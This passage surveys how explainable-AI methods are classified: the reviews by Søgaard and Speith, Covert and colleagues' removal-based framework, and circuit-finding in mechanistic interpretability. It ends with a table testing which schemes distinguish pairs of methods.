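Concept-based methods explain a model in terms of concepts rather than input features. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) scores how much a concept such as "striped" affects a network's output for a class. The user defines the concept with example pictures.

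Free-text explanations can mention features, concepts and reasoning steps together. Danilevsky and colleagues recommend checking how much of the process an explanation covers. One system for maths word problems shows the operations that led to its answer but not how it derived them from the text. Another adds a written account of the reasoning behind the formulas. A four-way grid would give both explanations the same label, even though the second covers more of the process.

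### Two reviews of the classifications

Søgaard examined ten published taxonomies and found that every one was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. A common inconsistency is mixing different kinds of property in one list. One taxonomy sorts explanations into examples, attributions, rules and "hidden semantics", although the last is part of the model and the others are forms of output. Redundancy arises when one label implies another. For example, a model-agnostic method works on any model, so it must be post-hoc, because a self-explaining method depends on the model's design. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* nevertheless presents these two distinctions as independent.

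Six methods appeared in more than one of the ten taxonomies, and four of the six received conflicting classifications. For example, most taxonomies classified LIME as local, but one classified it as both local and global. Six methods are too few to estimate the rate of disagreement reliably. Søgaard's reading is also questionable in one case. The review reports that Danilevsky and colleagues treat most attribution methods as global, but their counts put 27 of 29 papers on feature importance in the local categories.

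Søgaard's alternative grid classifies methods by the redefined local/global distinction and by whether they use a backward pass. Methods that send nothing back through the network count as forward.

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights, attention rollout, LIME | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Global | Probing classifiers, concept activation, clustering | Some methods that make a network sparser during training |

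Søgaard concludes from this grid that local backward methods always produce attributions, but this is an observation about existing methods and not a proof. Søgaard also concludes that no two methods from different cells can be equivalent, which is true of their procedures but not of their results. For example, occlusion runs forward and Integrated Gradients runs backward, but they return identical scores for a smooth additive model with a fixed baseline.

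Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of classifying explanation methods. Some papers sort methods by how they work, which suits people who develop new methods. Others sort them by what they return, which suits people choosing a tool for an application. A third group uses separate dimensions such as scope and stage, and a fourth combines all of these in one tree. Papers often labeled the same method differently.

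| Method | Label in one paper | Label in another |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Feature importance |
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanation | Example-based explanation |
| TCAV | Concept model | Meta-explanation |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient-based | Local perturbation |
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based | Uses the model's structure |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through a network. The two papers that classify it differently also classify Integrated Gradients differently, but in the opposite direction.

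Many of these conflicts arise because one method can fit several labels. LIME fits a surrogate model whose weights measure feature importance, so it is correctly labelled as both a surrogate method and a feature importance method. Several of the mixed taxonomies divide methods into simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation, and Speith notes that LIME belongs in all four groups. *GFGE* (2026) similarly notes that hybrids, such as counterfactuals guided by attribution scores, can have several valid labels.

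Speith proposes keeping the dimensions separate, allowing more than one label in each, and providing a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. This would remove many of the contradictions. But the dimension for results contains only feature relevance, surrogate models and examples. A minimal sufficient subset would presumably count as feature relevance, as would SHAP scores, even though they can rank the same features in the opposite order. Danilevsky and colleagues' list of techniques doesn't separate scores from subsets either.

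Newer surveys have not settled the matter. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes random forests and boosted trees as black boxes with an intrinsically interpretable component, because they can supply feature contributions. On that view, a forest's importance score is partly self-explaining, even though the forest can predict without it.

### Classifying by mechanism

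Covert and colleagues describe a method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures and how it summarises the results. The second choice determines whether the method is local or global, and the third determines whether it performs attribution or selection.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Remove each feature alone |
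| LIME (images) | Default values | One prediction | Additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal replacement | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Conditional replacement | Loss over a dataset | Shapley value |
| Permutation importance | Marginal replacement | Loss over a dataset | Remove each feature alone |
| L2X | Separately trained predictor | Difference from the full model's output | Subset with a high value |
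| INVASE | Training with features missing | Expected loss for one input | Subset with a high value |

Any way of removing features can be combined with any behaviour and any summary. The paper lists 14 removals, 6 behaviours and 8 summaries, which gives 672 combinations. Existing methods use fewer than 30 of them. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods from some of the unused combinations.

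This classification is more informative about a method than the four categories are. The summary largely determines how much computation a method needs, and removing each feature alone takes far less than computing exact Shapley values. Examining the removal rule can reveal hidden faults. For tabular data, LIME replaces a removed category with a draw from the feature's other values. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so removing home ownership from a homeowner's application always means treating the applicant as a non-owner. The score therefore compares owning a home with not owning one, though a user might assume it compares owning a home with ownership being unknown.

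The 26 methods do not include Integrated Gradients, attention weights, Anchors or abductive explanations. The three choices also do not capture every important difference between methods. L2X and REAL-X make the same three choices, but Covert and colleagues note that they give different explanations because they train their predictors differently. How the predictor is trained determines how easily the selector can encode the answer.

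### Scores and circuits inside a model

Covert and colleagues point out that removal can explain any function that tolerates missing inputs, including a part of a network. In that case, S is a set of internal components, such as neurons or attention heads, and the value function v(S) is the output when those components work normally and the others take stand-in values, often from a run on a different input. Researchers use the term "patching" for this replacement. As with input features, a method can either score every component or select a circuit, a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour.

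*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) matches methods for input features with methods for components and for training data. The table shows some of the pairs for features and components.

| Technique | For input features | For components |
|---|---|---|
| Direct removal or replacement | Occlusion | Causal tracing |
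| Shapley values | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
| Linear approximation | LIME | COAR |
| Gradient | Plain gradient | Attribution patching |
| Learned mask | L2X | Subnetwork probing |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the three fields have benefited from developing separately, and that their scheme leaves out some methods, such as sparse autoencoders. But the scheme also revealed a gap, since none of the component methods in their table used second derivatives, which measure how a slope changes. They suggested trying these. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) has since added a second-order correction to attribution patching.

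The scheme groups methods by technique, so it does not separate scores from circuits. Many researchers convert scores into circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as scoring every component or connection and then selecting a subset. This conversion has the same weaknesses as selecting features by cutting off a list of their scores.

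Redundant components are one of them. GPT-2, an early language model, has "name mover" heads that help it complete a sentence with the right person's name, and backup heads that take over if the main ones fail. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report that patching the main group alone gives it a score of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Something else takes over when the main group is gone, which is also why "nice" got a low occlusion score in the sentence-scoring model. When they also held sampled sets of later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

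Vaidyanathan and colleagues then trained a program to rank components by the effects of whole sets. It draws random sets much as L2X does, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. On five tasks and three models, its circuits beat those from fast approximate scores on two measures: the damage to the task when the circuit is patched, and that damage minus the average damage to other tasks. They report only that it did at least as well as exact scores for single heads, so its advantage over those is less clear.

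A cutoff can also turn a nearly correct ranking into the wrong circuit. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the reference circuit for the name task has 20 heads. Attribution patching found 19 of them but missed one that exact patching ranks 7th, because it ranked that head 27th. Sometimes there is no natural cutoff. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found scores spread so thinly that even the top components each held at most a fraction of a percent of the total. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a network that finds formulas to fit data, restoring the first 50 components in order of their individual scores brought no improvement, and a faithful circuit needed almost the whole model.

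Components that matter only together also get scores that are too low. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) re-ranks the components near the cutoff by measuring synergy:

synergy(a, b) = M({a, b}) − M({a}) − M({b})

where M is the performance recovered with only those components. If neither a nor b recovers anything alone but the pair recovers everything, M({a, b}) is 1 and so is the synergy.

A better search cannot fix scores that leave out such interactions. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual greedy selection with an exact search for the connected circuit with the highest total score. In early experiments, the circuits it found had much higher totals but were not much more faithful. Combined with other changes, the search improved each of two faithfulness measures for four of six model-task pairs. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores are inaccurate. But even accurate scores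 might not be enough, because a circuit's performance need not equal the sum of its parts' scores.

Other methods search for the circuit directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) adapts the approach behind abductive explanations to find circuits that provably stay within a set tolerance of the full model's output, either throughout a region of inputs or for a whole range of stand-in values for the removed components. Removing components one at a time does not always make such a circuit minimal. In a simplified version of the paper's example, component A equals x₂, components B and C both equal x₁, and the output is 1 when an odd number of components are 1. B and C cancel, so the output always equals x₂. If removed components count as 0, removing any one of the three changes the output for some input, but removing B and C together never changes it.

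This problem cannot arise for ordinary abductive explanations, because fixing more features never breaks the guarantee, whereas adding a component to a circuit can. Hadad and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the guarantee covers both the inputs and a wide enough range of stand-in values, and if those values also meet a condition on how they combine. One pass then finds a minimal circuit, and a hitting-set duality holds as it does for features.

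In tests on small image networks, circuits that passed a check on sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the surrounding region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the proved circuits always did. For handwritten digits, requiring a proof increased the average circuit size from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons and the computation time from 0.3 seconds to about 10 minutes. Current verification tools cannot handle the largest models.

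A circuit usually explains a task defined by a set of inputs, so it is neither fully local nor fully global. The choice of inputs can affect the result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a leading scoring method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

### What a label lets a user predict

A classification is useful if methods with the same label behave alike in ways that matter. One test is to take pairs of methods with a known difference and see which schemes separate them. A dash means that the scheme doesn't cover at least one of the two methods.

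| Pair | Known difference | Four categories | Score or subset | Forward or backward | Three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and SAGE | One prediction or a whole dataset | Separated | Same | Same | Separated |
| SHAP and abductive explanations | Can disagree about which feature matters | Same | Separated | – | – |
| SHAP with marginal and with conditional replacement | Only the second can credit a feature the model ignores | Same | Same | Same | Separated |
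| Occlusion and Integrated Gradients | Only the second needs a model with gradients | Same | Same | Separated | – |
| Anchors and abductive explanations | Holds for most sampled inputs or for every input | Same | Same | – | – |
| L2X and REAL-X | How easily the selection can encode the answer | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The four categories show whether an explanation fits the scope of the question and whether it needs an extra procedure. They are a reasonable starting point for a bank deciding whether it needs reasons for one refusal or an audit of the whole model. The bank also needs to know whether the output is a score or a subset, because a score supports the claim that income moved the prediction by some amount, while a subset supports the claim that income and debts were enough to produce it. The three choices are the most informative for interpreting a particular number, provided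 the method works by removing features.

None of the schemes separates Anchors from abductive explanations, or L2X from REAL-X. For Anchors and abductive explanations, the user has to check which inputs the guarantee covers. For L2X and REAL-X, the user has to check how the predictor was trained, then test the selected features with a network trained without the selector.
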